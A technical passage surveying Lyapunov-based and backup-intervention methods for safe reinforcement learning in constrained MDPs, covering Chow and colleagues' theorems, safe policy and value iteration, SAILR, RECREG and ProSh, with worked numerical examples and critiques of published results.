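A higher L can exclude a policy that a lower L allows, because L appears on both sides of the inequality and raising it at the next states makes the condition harder to meet. In the shortcut example, with a baseline that takes the shortcut with probability 0.1, an extra cost of 0.05 at start gives L(start) = 0.15 and L(hazard) = 1, so the agent may take the shortcut with probability up to 0.15. A further extra cost of 0.5 at hazard raises L(start) to 0.2 and L(hazard) to 1.5, which lowers the limit to 0.2/1.5, or about 0.13. Sikchi and colleagues' statement that a larger extra cost ensures a larger set of allowed policies is therefore not true in general.

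Chow and colleagues rule out both problems by assuming that the baseline is close enough to the optimal policy. Let D̄ be the highest expected constraint cost that any policy can incur from any state. The closeness assumption is

max ε*(s) ≤ D_max · min{ (d0 − D^B(s₀)) / (H·D_max), (H·D_max − D̄) / (H·D_max + D̄) },

where the maximum on the left is over all states. Their first theorem states that, under this assumption, L_ε* is a Lyapunov function and allows an optimal policy.

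The fraction that contains the slack, d0 − D^B(s₀), keeps L_ε*(s₀) within the budget d0. A run of the baseline has at most H steps, so its extra costs add up to at most H times the largest ε*. The assumption limits this total to the slack.

The fraction that contains D̄ ensures that the optimal policy is allowed. Let e(s) = ε*(s) − ε(s) be the amount by which the bound overestimates the exact extra cost, and let G(s) be the expected total of e over a run of the baseline from s. Then L_ε* = D* + G. The optimal policy satisfies the one-step inequality for D* with equality, so L_ε* allows it if E_*[G(s′)] ≤ G(s). Since G(s) = e(s) + E_B[G(s′)], this is the same as

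E_*[ G(s′) ] − E_B[ G(s′) ] ≤ e(s).

The left side is at most 2·TV(s)·H·max e, because G is at most H times the largest e. The exact extra cost ε(s) is at most 2·TV(s)·D̄ in size, so e(s) lies between 2(H·D_max − D̄)·TV(s) and 2(H·D_max + D̄)·TV(s). Using the upper limit for max e and the lower limit for e(s), the inequality holds in every state if

2H · max TV ≤ (H·D_max − D̄) / (H·D_max + D̄).

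Multiplying both sides by D_max turns the left side into the largest ε*, which gives the remaining part of the closeness assumption.

In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) restate the result for discounted problems, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H. The assumption is much more restrictive than it looks, and they acknowledge that it is hard to verify without a good estimate of the distance to the optimal policy.

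### The safe Bellman operator

In a constrained MDP, an agent can't choose the best action in each state separately, as it could in an ordinary MDP, because whether a risky action is allowed in one state depends on how much risk the agent takes in the others. A Lyapunov function removes this dependence by setting a risk limit for each state in advance.

The agent can then use what Chow and colleagues call the safe Bellman operator. In terms of reward, it is

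(T_L V)(s) = max Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the maximum is over the action probabilities that L allows in s, and the value is zero once the episode has ended.

The limit in each state is a single linear inequality in the action probabilities. Finding the maximum is therefore a small linear program, which has a solution that mixes at most two actions. Because it can mix actions, the method can recover the policy with p = 0.2 in the shortcut example, even though no fixed reward makes that policy the only optimal one.

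The set of allowed probabilities depends on L and not on V, so it stays the same when V changes. The operator is therefore monotone for the same reason as the ordinary one.

To prove that the operator is a contraction, Chow and colleagues measure the distance between two value functions with a different weight for each state. Let w(s) be the longest expected remaining time from s, in steps, under any allowed policy. The current step counts as one, so for every allowed policy

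E_π[ w(s′) ] ≤ w(s) − 1.

Now suppose V and W differ by at most Δ·w(s) in every state. For any allowed action probabilities, the averages over next states differ by at most

Δ · E_π[ w(s′) ] ≤ Δ · (w(s) − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/w_max) · Δ · w(s),

where w_max is the largest weight. Taking the maximum over the same set of probabilities preserves this bound. Each update therefore multiplies the largest weighted difference by at most 1 − 1/w_max, so the operator is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point.

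In the shortcut example with p limited to 0.2, the weights are 1.2 at start and 1 at hazard. The factor is then 1/6, compared with 1/2 when all policies are allowed. If the longest expected time is 50 steps, the factor is 0.98, the same as with a discount factor of 0.98, and the weighted error can take up to 35 updates to halve.

*Optimal variance-reduced stochastic approximation in Banach spaces* (2022) gives a factor of the same form for unconstrained problems that end in a terminal state. *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming* (2016) adds that one set of weights can work for all policies when every policy is certain to reach the terminal state. This still holds when fewer policies are allowed, because removing policies cannot lengthen the longest remaining time.

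### Why the fixed point solves the constrained problem

Let V_L be the fixed point of the safe Bellman operator for L = L_ε*. Chow and colleagues' second theorem states that, under the closeness assumption, V_L(s₀) is the highest expected reward of any feasible policy, and that the agent can achieve it by choosing, in each state, allowed action probabilities that attain the maximum in the operator.

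V_L(s₀) cannot exceed the best feasible reward because it is the expected reward of a feasible policy. Let π_L be the policy that attains the maximum in every state. L allows π_L in every state, so π_L is feasible. Because π_L attains the maximum, its own Bellman operator for the reward also leaves V_L unchanged. The only fixed point of that operator is the value function of π_L, so V_L(s₀) is the expected reward of π_L.

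It cannot be lower either. Under the closeness assumption, L allows the optimal policy π*, so the probabilities that π* uses are among those over which the safe operator maximises. If T^{π*} is the Bellman operator of π* for the reward, then

V_L = T_L V_L ≥ T^{π*} V_L.

The operator T^{π*} is monotone, so applying it again to both sides preserves the inequality. With repeated application, the right side converges to the value function of π*, so V_L(s₀) is at least the reward of π*. The two values are therefore equal, and π_L is optimal.

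Only the second half of this proof requires L to allow the optimal policy π*. If L is within the budget but excludes π*, the fixed point still gives a feasible policy that is the best L allows, but it may have a lower return than the constrained optimum.

The theorem applies only to the starting state. At any other state s, V_L(s) is the value of continuing from s under the limits L sets, which may differ from d0. An agent that started in hazard would incur a cost of 1 whatever it did, so no policy would be feasible with a budget of 0.2. V_L(hazard) is still well defined and equals 0, because L(hazard) is at least 1.

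Chow and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this was the first result to connect optimal policies in constrained MDPs with Bellman's principle of optimality, which underlies the state-by-state choice of actions. A designer can find an optimal policy without a baseline by solving one linear program over the visit frequencies, if the problem is finite and its transition probabilities are known. Chow and colleagues looked further because they considered it unclear how to extend that linear program to very large problems or to learning, where the transition probabilities are unknown. Many learning algorithms already use Bellman updates, so an operator that keeps the cost within the budget is easier to build into them.

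### The shortcut example with a baseline

Suppose the baseline takes the shortcut with probability 0.1. Its expected constraint cost is 0.1, so its slack is 0.1. The best feasible policy takes the shortcut with probability p = 0.2, so the total variation distance between the two policies at start is 0.1. In hazard the agent has no choice, so the distance and the extra cost there are zero, and L(hazard) = 1. The one-step inequality at start is then p ≤ L(start).

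| Extra cost at start | L(start) | Largest allowed p | Within the budget of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| Exact ε = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| Bound ε* = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |

The exact extra cost is the optimal policy's expected next-state cost minus the baseline's, which is 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Adding it raises L(start) to 0.2. The safe Bellman operator then gives hazard a value of 0 and start a value of 0.2, the maximum of p over 0 ≤ p ≤ 0.2. This start value is the constrained optimum, and only the policy p = 0.2 attains it.

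An episode lasts at most two steps and the highest cost per step is 1, so the bound is ε* = 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4. This raises L(start) to 0.5, and an agent that relied on this value could take the shortcut half the time, incurring two and a half times the budgeted cost. The closeness assumption excludes this case because it requires ε* to be at most 0.1/2 = 0.05.

The bound is four times the exact value because it includes the unnecessary factor of 2 and allows for two steps of constraint cost after the agent leaves start, when only one step remains. Correcting both would give an extra cost of 0.1 and recover the optimal policy.

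## How close the baseline must be to the optimal policy

Chow and colleagues' optimality theorem assumes that the baseline is close to the optimal policy. If the optimal policy uses its whole budget, only a baseline that is already optimal satisfies this assumption, so the theorem does not help a designer who wants to improve a safe policy until it uses the whole budget. The method still produces safe policies, because the feasibility proof does not need the assumption.

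### The assumption in numbers

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a 25-by-25 grid. An agent has up to 200 steps to reach a destination and incurs a constraint cost of 1 for each step on an obstacle. The budget is 5, so the slack is at most 5, even for a baseline that never touches an obstacle. Since ε*(s) = 2·H·D_max·TV(s), the part of the assumption that contains the slack becomes

TV(s) ≤ slack / (2·H²·D_max) = 5 / (2 × 200² × 1) ≈ 0.00006

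in every state. If the baseline always moves left in some state, the optimal policy must also move left there more than 99.99% of the time. If the two policies choose different actions in even one state, their distance there is 1, which is 16,000 times the limit.

The other part of the assumption depends on D̄, the highest expected constraint cost of any policy from any state. If some policy can incur the maximum cost at every step of a full-length episode, D̄ equals H·D_max and the allowed distance is zero. On the grid, an agent can come close to this by moving back and forth between two neighbouring obstacles. A random move replaces the chosen one 5% of the time, which reduces the expected cost from 200 to about 192. The limit on the distance is then about 0.00005, slightly stricter than the limit from the slack.

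### Why only an optimal baseline qualifies

In the shortcut example, a baseline that takes the shortcut with probability below 0.2 has slack equal to its distance from the optimal policy. If both equal x, the bound ε* is 4x. The assumption requires ε* to be at most half the slack, or x/2, which is true only when x = 0.

The same thing happens in general. Chow and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their cost-shaping lemma:

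1. The exact extra cost ε(s) is at most H·D_max·TV(s), half of the bound ε*(s).
2. Over a run of the baseline, which has at most H steps, the extra costs have an expected sum of D*(s₀) − D^B(s₀). This gap between the two policies' constraint costs is therefore at most H²·D_max·max TV.
3. The closeness assumption requires the slack to be at least 2·H²·D_max·max TV, which is at least twice the gap.

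If the constraint is binding, the optimal policy has a cost of exactly d0, so the gap equals the slack. The slack must then be at least twice itself, which is possible only if it is zero. The assumption then requires the largest distance to be zero as well, so the baseline and the optimal policy are identical.

If the constraint is not binding, the optimal policy's expected cost is below the budget. Suppose another policy exceeded the budget and had a higher expected return. Attainable visit frequencies form a convex set, so any weighted average of the two policies' frequencies is also attainable by some policy. If the second policy's weight is positive but small enough, the resulting policy stays within budget and has a higher expected return than the optimal policy, which is a contradiction. The optimal policy is therefore also optimal without the constraint.

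So the theorem covers only baselines that need no improvement and problems in which the budget does not reduce the reward the agent can earn. Removing the unnecessary factor of 2 from ε* would not change this. Step 2 allows for H further steps of constraint cost after every step of the run, even though fewer remain as the run goes on. Counting only the remaining steps cuts the largest possible gap by more than half. The discounted version, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H, has the same problem.

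None of this affects safety: the policies that a Lyapunov function allows are feasible however far the baseline is from the optimum.

### Dividing up the slack

Chow and colleagues' algorithms do not use ε*. They replace it with an extra cost that the designer can compute from the baseline alone. Let N(s) be the expected number of visits that the baseline makes to state s. The extra costs must satisfy

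Σ N(s)·ε(s) ≤ d0 − D^B(s₀), with ε(s) ≥ 0,

which keeps L(s₀) within the budget. Among all such choices, they look for the one with the largest sum Σ ε(s), hoping that it allows more policies and so is more likely to allow the optimal one.

This is a linear program. A unit of extra cost uses up the least slack in the state that the baseline visits least, so the solution spends all the slack there. In every other state the extra cost is zero, and the agent can accept more future constraint cost only if it also becomes less likely to reach the rarely visited state. If the baseline never visits some state, the program has no finite solution, because extra cost there uses up no slack.

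The alternative is a constant extra cost, equal to the slack divided by the expected length of a baseline run. If that length is hard to compute, the designer can divide by the upper bound H instead.

In the shortcut example, a baseline that takes the shortcut with probability 0.1 visits start once per run and hazard 0.1 times on average. The slack is 0.1 and the expected length is 1.1 steps. The agent may take the shortcut with probability up to L(start)/L(hazard):

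| Choice of extra cost | At start | At hazard | L(start) | L(hazard) | Largest allowed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Constant, slack divided by H = 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.155 | 1.05 | 0.148 |
| Constant, slack divided by 1.1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.2 | 1.091 | 0.183 |
| Exact ε from the lemma | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The linear program has the largest total extra cost but allows no improvement. It doubles L at hazard, which makes the shortcut look twice as costly and cancels the benefit of the higher L at start. The slack is useful at start, where the agent makes its choice, but the linear program puts it elsewhere because the baseline visits start more often.

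The constant version works much better here, and repeating it helps further. Each round uses five-sixths of the remaining slack, so if the policy with p = 0.183 becomes the new baseline, the next limit is 0.197 and the one after that is 0.1995.

### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Safe policy iteration (SPI) is an algorithm that carries out this repetition, starting from a feasible policy. In each round, it computes a new Lyapunov function L and the policy's expected reward from every state. Then, in each state, it picks the allowed action probabilities that maximize the sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state. The resulting policy becomes the next baseline.

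Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in the sequence is feasible and that the expected reward never falls in any state. Feasibility follows from the one-step inequality. For the reward, they note that L always allows the current baseline because the extra costs are non-negative. The new policy's one-step value is therefore at least as high as the baseline's value in every state. Because the Bellman operator is monotone, the new policy's long-run value is also at least as high.

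The rewards converge because they never fall and have an upper bound. To prove that the policies converge too, Chow and colleagues add small regularising terms that give each optimisation a single solution.

However, SPI may converge to a suboptimal policy. Suppose a run offers two shortcuts in a row, each through a hazard with a constraint cost of 1. The first earns 1 and the second earns 2, and the budget is 0.2. The best policy takes only the second, with probability 0.2, and earns 0.4. If SPI starts from a baseline that always goes slow and uses the constant extra cost, the first round allows each shortcut with probability 0.091. Later rounds raise both probabilities towards 0.1, where the slack runs out and the reward is 0.3. Moving budget from the first shortcut to the second would then violate the one-step inequality, because it would increase the expected future cost just before the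 second shortcut and there is no slack left.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms are not guaranteed to find an optimal policy. They justify the repetition by arguing that once the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy, their first theorem ensures that the allowed set contains one. But when the constraint is binding, the baseline is close enough only if it is already optimal. Moreover, the theorem is about the function built from ε*, which the algorithms do not use.

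Safe value iteration (SVI) performs one Bellman update over the allowed action probabilities instead of fully evaluating each policy. It then takes the best allowed policy for the updated values and uses that policy to compute the next L. Chow and colleagues prove that the policies remain feasible, but do not prove that each one improves on the last. They also state that SVI converges, but their proof shows that the computed value approaches the return from following the whole sequence of policies, which does not imply that the policies stop changing.

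### Limiting the distance between successive policies

A designer can limit how much each update changes the policy, even though they cannot measure its distance to the unknown optimum. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, prove that an update of their algorithm keeps the policy feasible if the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most slack/(2·D_max·H²) in every state. The closeness assumption uses the same expression, but here the designer knows both policies.

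The limit guarantees feasibility by itself, because an update of this size can raise the expected constraint cost by at most half the slack (steps 1 and 2 above). But the limit can also make progress very slow. With the grid's horizon and budget, completely changing the action in one state would take at least 16,000 updates.

Satija and colleagues also impose a condition in each state. The estimated cost that the agent has incurred on the way to the state, which they call a backward value function, plus the expected cost still to come must be within the budget. They note that this is generally stricter than the original constraint, so the final policy may be suboptimal. In the shortcut example, every run through hazard has a cost of 1, so no policy meets the condition there with a budget of 0.2.

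Satija and colleagues had a partly computational motive. The Lyapunov method requires solving linear programs in each round, and they object that the available shortcuts lose the theoretical guarantees. Their own condition has a simple closed-form solution for continuous actions once they replace the constraint with a linear approximation.

### The 2018 grid experiments

In Chow and colleagues' grid experiment, the agent starts in one corner and has to reach a random point on the opposite side. Each move costs 1, and reaching the destination gives a reward of 1,000. In the planning tests, the researchers gave the algorithms the transition probabilities and started them from the policy with the lowest constraint cost. The researchers varied the share of cells with obstacles from 0 to 50% and averaged each result over 20 trials.

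SPI stayed within the budget and performed well at every obstacle density. SVI also stayed within the budget and was nearly optimal with few obstacles, but it earned less reward as the number of obstacles grew, which Chow and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. The two older one-step conditions produced safe policies that earned little more than the initial policy. The Lagrangian method was nearly optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget at high densities.

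On a 60-by-60 grid, one round of SPI or SVI took about 25 seconds. SPI needed about 60 rounds (25 minutes) and SVI about 200 (83 minutes). A single linear program over the visit frequencies took more than 9,500 seconds (about 2 hours 40 minutes), but it returns an exact optimum. A designer might well prefer the linear program for a problem of this size with known probabilities.

### SDQN and SDPI

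When the agent does not know the transition probabilities, it has to estimate the Lyapunov function from experience. Chow and colleagues developed two algorithms for this, safe DQN (SDQN) and safe DPI (SDPI). SDQN builds on DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and SDPI builds on policy iteration. Both train separate networks to predict the future task cost, the future constraint cost and the number of steps left. The constant extra cost is then

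ε = (d0 − predicted constraint cost from the start) / predicted length of the run,

and the Lyapunov function is the predicted constraint cost plus ε times the predicted number of steps left. For a batch of states, the algorithm solves the small linear program that gives the best allowed action probabilities, and trains a policy network to imitate the solutions.

All three predictions and the imitation can introduce errors, so the feasibility proof no longer applies exactly. SDPI can limit the effect of these errors by mixing only part of the new policy into the old one.

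The learning tests used budgets of 1 and 5, and the agent observed either its position or an image of the whole grid. SDQN and SDPI earned good returns, in some cases similar to those of the unconstrained algorithms. Once they found a safe policy, their later policies remained safe. The Lagrangian agents often earned less and exceeded the budget more, even though Chow and colleagues had searched extensively for a good multiplier.

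However, training began from a randomised policy to make the task harder, whereas the theory requires a feasible baseline. The tests therefore show that the algorithms can recover from an unsafe start, but they do not test the guarantee of safety from the first update.

### Continuous actions

A linear program over action probabilities is impractical when an action is something like a set of motor forces. Chow and colleagues adapted the method to such problems in 2019, using discounted costs and a constant extra cost of (1 − γ) times the slack. This adds the same amount to L in every state, so the one-step condition allows the new policy to raise the expected future constraint cost in each state by at most (1 − γ) times the slack. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 5, the limit is 0.05.

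Chow and colleagues tried two ways of enforcing this limit. The first, called θ-projection, restricts the change in the policy network's parameters θ. A continuous problem has infinitely many states, each with its own condition, so they average the condition over the states the agent has visited. This lets the agent exceed the limit in some states if it stays below it in others. They show that the averaged condition is equivalent to the constraint in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an existing method from 2017.

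The second, a-projection, corrects each action a. The network proposes an action, and a final "safety layer" replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies a linear approximation of the condition. Let g be the gradient of the future constraint cost with respect to the action, evaluated at the baseline's action a_B. The corrected action is

a − λg, with λ = max(0, (g·(a − a_B) − ε) / (g·g)).

The formula in the 2019 paper has a plus sign before λg, which would push the action further over the limit. For example, if a = 1, a_B = 0, g = 2 and ε = 1, the proposed action raises the cost by 2. A minus sign would change the action to 0.5, which raises the cost by exactly 1, while the printed plus sign changes it to 1.5, which raises the cost by 3.

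Both projections rely on approximations, so Chow and colleagues added a safeguard that lowers a policy's constraint cost when it exceeds the limit. In four simulated robot tasks, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the limit, while the Lagrangian agents hovered around it. Action projection often learned faster and had fewer violations than parameter projection. The comparison with CPO is less informative because Chow and colleagues replaced CPO with their own parameter-projection algorithm, which omits CPO's line search.

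Chow and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to navigate through a building, with a limit on the total impact of its collisions. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal more often than the others, but every algorithm finished training above the limit. They attribute this to estimation errors, randomness in the task and an overly strict limit. They then tested the action-projection policy on a real Fetch robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office, avoiding furniture and people. The robot wobbled more than in simulation, and in several cases it stopped when it could not find a clear path.

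### Later tests and criticism

Sikchi and colleagues measured safety during training more directly, by counting how many of the policies an algorithm tried were over budget. The original code for the 2019 method was not available, so they wrote their own version of its action projection. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian and with their own method, LBPO, on twelve Safety Gym tasks. This table gives five of them, with each return as a fraction of that of unconstrained PPO:

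| Task | Action projection: unsafe policies | Return | PPO-Lagrangian: unsafe policies | Return | LBPO: unsafe policies | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 78% | 0.45 | 48% | 0.83 | 4% | 0.48 |
| PointGoal2 | 98% | 0.00 | 60% | 0.20 | 34% | 0.03 |
| CarGoal1 | 54% | 0.10 | 56% | 0.45 | 3% | 0.38 |
| CarPush2 | 23% | 0.37 | 58% | 0.35 | 3% | 0.43 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0% | 0.00 | 90% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.01 |

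On PointGoal1, a method designed for safe training produced more unsafe policies than the Lagrangian method, which does not guarantee safe training. On PointGoal2, Sikchi and colleagues could not find a safe policy even by training only to reduce the constraint cost. Action projection produced no unsafe policies on the four tasks with the Doggo robot, but it also received almost no reward, so those results are little evidence of whether it can combine safety with useful behaviour.

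Sikchi and colleagues conclude that the safety of CPO and the 2019 method comes mostly from "backtracking", a recovery rule that takes effect after a violation. Their figures only partly support this for the 2019 method. It had fewer unsafe policies than their backtracking baseline on eight of the twelve tasks, sometimes by a wide margin (23% against 79% on CarPush2), so the projection seems to help.

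LBPO keeps the same one-step condition but replaces the projection with a logarithmic barrier. If an action raises the expected future constraint cost by x, the penalty is −β log(ε − x), which grows without limit as x approaches ε. LBPO computes the gradient of this penalty at the current policy, where x = 0 and the slope is β/ε. To first order, the barrier therefore puts a weight of β/ε on constraint cost, and this weight rises as the slack shrinks. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 20β when the slack is 5 and 100β when it is 1. Unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, it rises before the policy exceeds the budget.

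*Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh, 2021) points out a separate problem, which is that designers of complex systems often don't have a feasible baseline. The paper combines SDQN with a Transformer, a neural network that lets the agent use its past observations, and with a set of networks that predict the probability of a violation. The agent picks the action with the lowest weighted sum of the predicted probability and the uncertainty in that prediction.

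In Jeddi and colleagues' grid tests, SDQN became safe only towards the end of training, while the new method satisfied the constraint from the early episodes. The results were similar on a partly visible 16-by-16 grid with eight moving obstacles. These comparisons change both the memory and the action rule, so they do not show which change helped. The paper also sets the weight on uncertainty to −2,000. Because the agent minimises the weighted sum, a negative weight favours actions whose risk is uncertain, which is the opposite of the caution the paper describes.

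Kushwaha and Biron still list the dependence on an initial safe policy as an open problem. They add that the set of allowed policies can be empty or numerically fragile, and that projecting actions can bias learning and suppress exploration. The allowed set always contains the feasible baseline when the calculations are exact, but this is not guaranteed when the agent has to estimate the Lyapunov function or starts from an unsafe policy.

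## Handing control to a backup policy during training

A safe baseline policy can also serve as a backup that takes over whenever the learner proposes an action that looks too risky. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents one such method, SAILR. The backup protects the agent during training, while the agent learns from a shaped problem in which every override lowers its reward. The designer removes the backup after training, when the agent should be safe without it.

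SAILR is for discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1, in which the agent gets no more reward after entering an unsafe state. Entering an unsafe state has a constraint cost of 1, so the expected discounted cost, called the risk below, is the probability of failure with later failures weighted less.

### When the backup takes over

Let μ be the backup, and let Q(s, a) estimate the risk of taking action a in state s and letting the backup act from then on. Q(s, μ) is the risk if the backup also chooses the first action. The backup takes over if

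Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where the designer chooses the threshold η. The left side is the "advantage" of the action, although here a positive advantage is bad.

Comparing the action with the backup leaves the learner in control in states where the backup can't help. If a car will crash whatever the backup does, every action has a risk of 1 and an advantage of 0, so the learner keeps control and can look for a way out. A rule that limited the risk Q itself would hand control to a backup that can't prevent the crash.

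With exact estimates and η = 0, every action the agent takes is at most as risky as the backup's choice, and it follows that the whole run is too. For approximate estimates, Wagener and colleagues require

Q(s, a) + σ ≥ d(s) + γ E[ Q(s′, μ) ],

where σ is an allowance for error. They point out that such a Q is a kind of Lyapunov function. When σ is 0, Q is an upper bound on the backup's true risk.

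### The surrogate problem

The shaped problem, which Wagener and colleagues call the surrogate, is identical to the original until the agent proposes an action that triggers an override. The agent then receives a reward of −1 and moves to an absorbing state, where it stays and earns nothing. The backup policy takes control of the real system, but the learning algorithm treats the run as over.

The surrogate is an unconstrained MDP, so any standard algorithm can solve it. An optimal policy never triggers an override, however small the penalty. The proof relies on each state having at least one permitted action, which holds because the action with the lowest Q can't be riskier than the backup's average choice. An agent that replaces its forbidden proposals with permitted ones avoids the penalty and keeps the run going, which can only help because rewards are never negative.

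If some state has no permitted action, the penalty can again arrive too late to deter the agent from entering it. In Wagener and colleagues' counterexample, the agent earns a reward of 1 for entering such a state. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 on the next step, entering still returns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent enters. If the override comes 20 steps after the agent enters, the penalty has to exceed about 8 to deter it.

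Negative rewards would also break the proof. With γ = 0.99, an agent that loses 1 per step forever has a return of −100, so it would have an incentive to accept an override that ends its losses.

### Bounds on risk and lost reward

During training, the risk of the agent and backup together is at most

Q(s₀, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ),

whatever the learner proposes. After training, the agent's risk without the backup is at most this amount plus ε, where ε is the gap between its return in the surrogate and the best possible return there.

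The backup's own risk enters both bounds at full size. The threshold enters multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), because the agent may add a risk of η at every step. The proof also contains a tighter bound, (Q(s₀, μ) + k)/(1 + k) with k = (σ + η)/(1 − γ). For a perfectly safe backup, exact estimates and γ = 0.99, the two versions give:

| Threshold η | Stated bound on training risk | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
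| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.08 | uninformative | 89% |
| 0.2 | uninformative | 95% |

The agent can also lose reward because the backup blocks good actions. Let P be the discounted probability that the optimal policy for the constrained problem would trigger an override. The trained agent's return is then lower than that policy's by at most

(1 + 1/(1 − γ)) P + ε,

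which Wagener and colleagues round up to 2P/(1 − γ) + ε. With γ = 0.99 and P = 5%, the first term is about 5, out of a maximum return of 100. Raising η can only shrink the set of blocked actions, so it lowers P at the price of more risk.

The ε term can make the safety bound on a policy's risk uninformative, because even a policy within 1% of the maximum return can have ε = 1. Changing the penalty from 1 to R changes the term to ε/R, so a larger penalty tightens the safety bound but increases the bound on lost reward.

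### What the backup has to be good at

Neither bound contains the backup's reward or its distance from the optimal policy, so SAILR does not need a closeness assumption like Chow and colleagues'. The backup only has to keep the system safe after it takes over. Wagener and colleagues make an even weaker assumption, that the backup is safe when run from the start of an episode. This is enough because the rule blocks actions that would lead to states where the backup is much less safe.

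An overcautious backup can still reduce the agent's reward. In the earlier example where the shortcut leads to hazard only 10% of the time, always taking it is within the budget. But if the backup always goes slow and η is 0, the shortcut has an advantage of 0.1 without discounting, so the backup blocks it and the agent gets no reward. A backup that takes the shortcut would permit it, as would raising η to 0.1, but the higher threshold would also let the agent add that much risk at every step of a long run.

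In the original shortcut example, with the same backup, the shortcut has an advantage of 1. A threshold below 1 always blocks it and a threshold of 1 or more always permits it, so SAILR cannot find the policy with p = 0.2. Wagener and colleagues note that the loss disappears if the optimal policy has no risk, η is 0, and Q is the lowest achievable risk.

A backup with too few skills reduces reward in a different way. Suppose the only route to a reward crosses a narrow ledge, where the agent is safe if it keeps walking but falls if it stops. A backup that always stops is safe at the start, but it makes the ledge look deadly, so the agent never learns to cross. The backup must be able to get the agent safely off the ledge, but it doesn't have to lead the agent onto it.

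Similarly, Goodall and Belardinelli say that RECREG's backup need only be "good enough" from the initial states. RECREG predicts an action's risk assuming that the backup acts from the next step on. Recovery RL, an earlier method, predicts the risk under the combined policy of the learner and backup, so it can block actions from which the backup could have recovered.

RECREG's safety theorem needs a correction, because the backup's initial risk can add to the risk of later steps. Under the theorem, the total risk is at most ε if the backup's initial risk is below ε and the limits on the risk of each step add up to at most ε. Suppose ε is 1%, each of two steps has a limit of 0.5%, and the backup's initial risk is 0.9%. If the backup acts first, then in the runs that turn out well the learner may take an action with a risk of 0.4%, which brings the total to about 1.3%. The designer can repair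 the guarantee by keeping the sum of the backup's initial risk and the step limits within ε.

Predicting whether the backup will succeed can also be slow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) requires that the backup can return the system to a certified region within a fixed number of steps, and this calculation takes up most of the training time when it runs at every step. If the agent has to learn the intervention rule from its own data, the rule can stay too cautious because blocked actions produce no data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore considers letting the agent explore beyond the permitted actions, which reduces safety somewhat.

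### SAILR's experiments

Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR, using PPO as its learning algorithm, against CPO, a Lagrangian method, and a variant of the Lagrangian method that filters actions with a learned critic. In the first task, a point robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre horizontally. The backup policy braked the robot to a halt. Over ten training runs per method, all three versions of SAILR had fewer violations during training, were safer after training and achieved higher final return than the other methods.

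In the second task, a simulated half-cheetah had to keep one of its links between heights of 0.4 and 1 while running. Over eight runs, SAILR had "orders of magnitude fewer" violations in training than the other methods, and its final return was similar to CPO's. One version intervened only when it predicted that the next step would take the link above 0.9 or below 0.4. This version had no violations in training, but its agent was consistently unsafe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues suspect that some states had no permitted action, as in their counterexample. Agents trained with a backup that planned 16 steps ahead were safe after training, though each run took 24 hours on a 64-core server.

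The bounds do not explain most of this success. The half-cheetah's planning backup used η = 0.2 and one version of the point robot used η = 0.08, both with γ = 0.99, and the bounds allow almost any risk at those thresholds. The main precaution was a shaped constraint cost that started to rise before the robot reached the boundary, 0.5 units away in the point task. With the original cost, only the point robot with an accurate model combined few violations in training with a high return. Another version used a model with half the robot's true mass, which at the top speed of 2 predicts a stopping distance of about 1 unit when the robot needs 2. Shaping the cost greatly reduced the violations caused by this error.

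### ProSh: a shield on the action probabilities

SAILR evaluates each proposed action separately, so it can't allow a risky action only some of the time. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) corrects the action probabilities instead. ProSh adds a risk budget x to the state, and the agent proposes a future cost y to allow itself after each action a. A learned "backup critic" Q_b(s, a) estimates the lowest expected constraint cost achievable after a. The backup policy picks the action with the lowest estimate, so the designer doesn't have to supply a safe policy in advance.

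Without discounting, the shield works as follows:

1. It raises each y to at least Q_b(s, a).
2. If the average y is within the budget x, it leaves the probabilities unchanged.
3. If not, it mixes in the backup action with just enough probability to bring the average down to x.

If x is too small even for the backup action, the backup acts.

In the shortcut example, an agent that always proposes the shortcut needs y = 1 but has a budget of 0.2. The backup action, slow, has an estimated cost of 0. The shield therefore replaces the shortcut with slow 80% of the time, which gives the optimal policy, p = 0.2.

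Without the first step, the agent could attach y = 0 to the shortcut and pass the shield every time. The paper's definition correctly uses the larger of y and Q_b, but its description of the software gives the smaller, which would allow this.

### Why the cost bound depends on the critic

After an action, the new budget is

x′ = y − Q_b(s, a) + Q_b(s′),

where Q_b(s′) is the lowest estimate in the next state. The spare budget, y − Q_b(s, a), carries over as in Brahmanage and Kumar's method.

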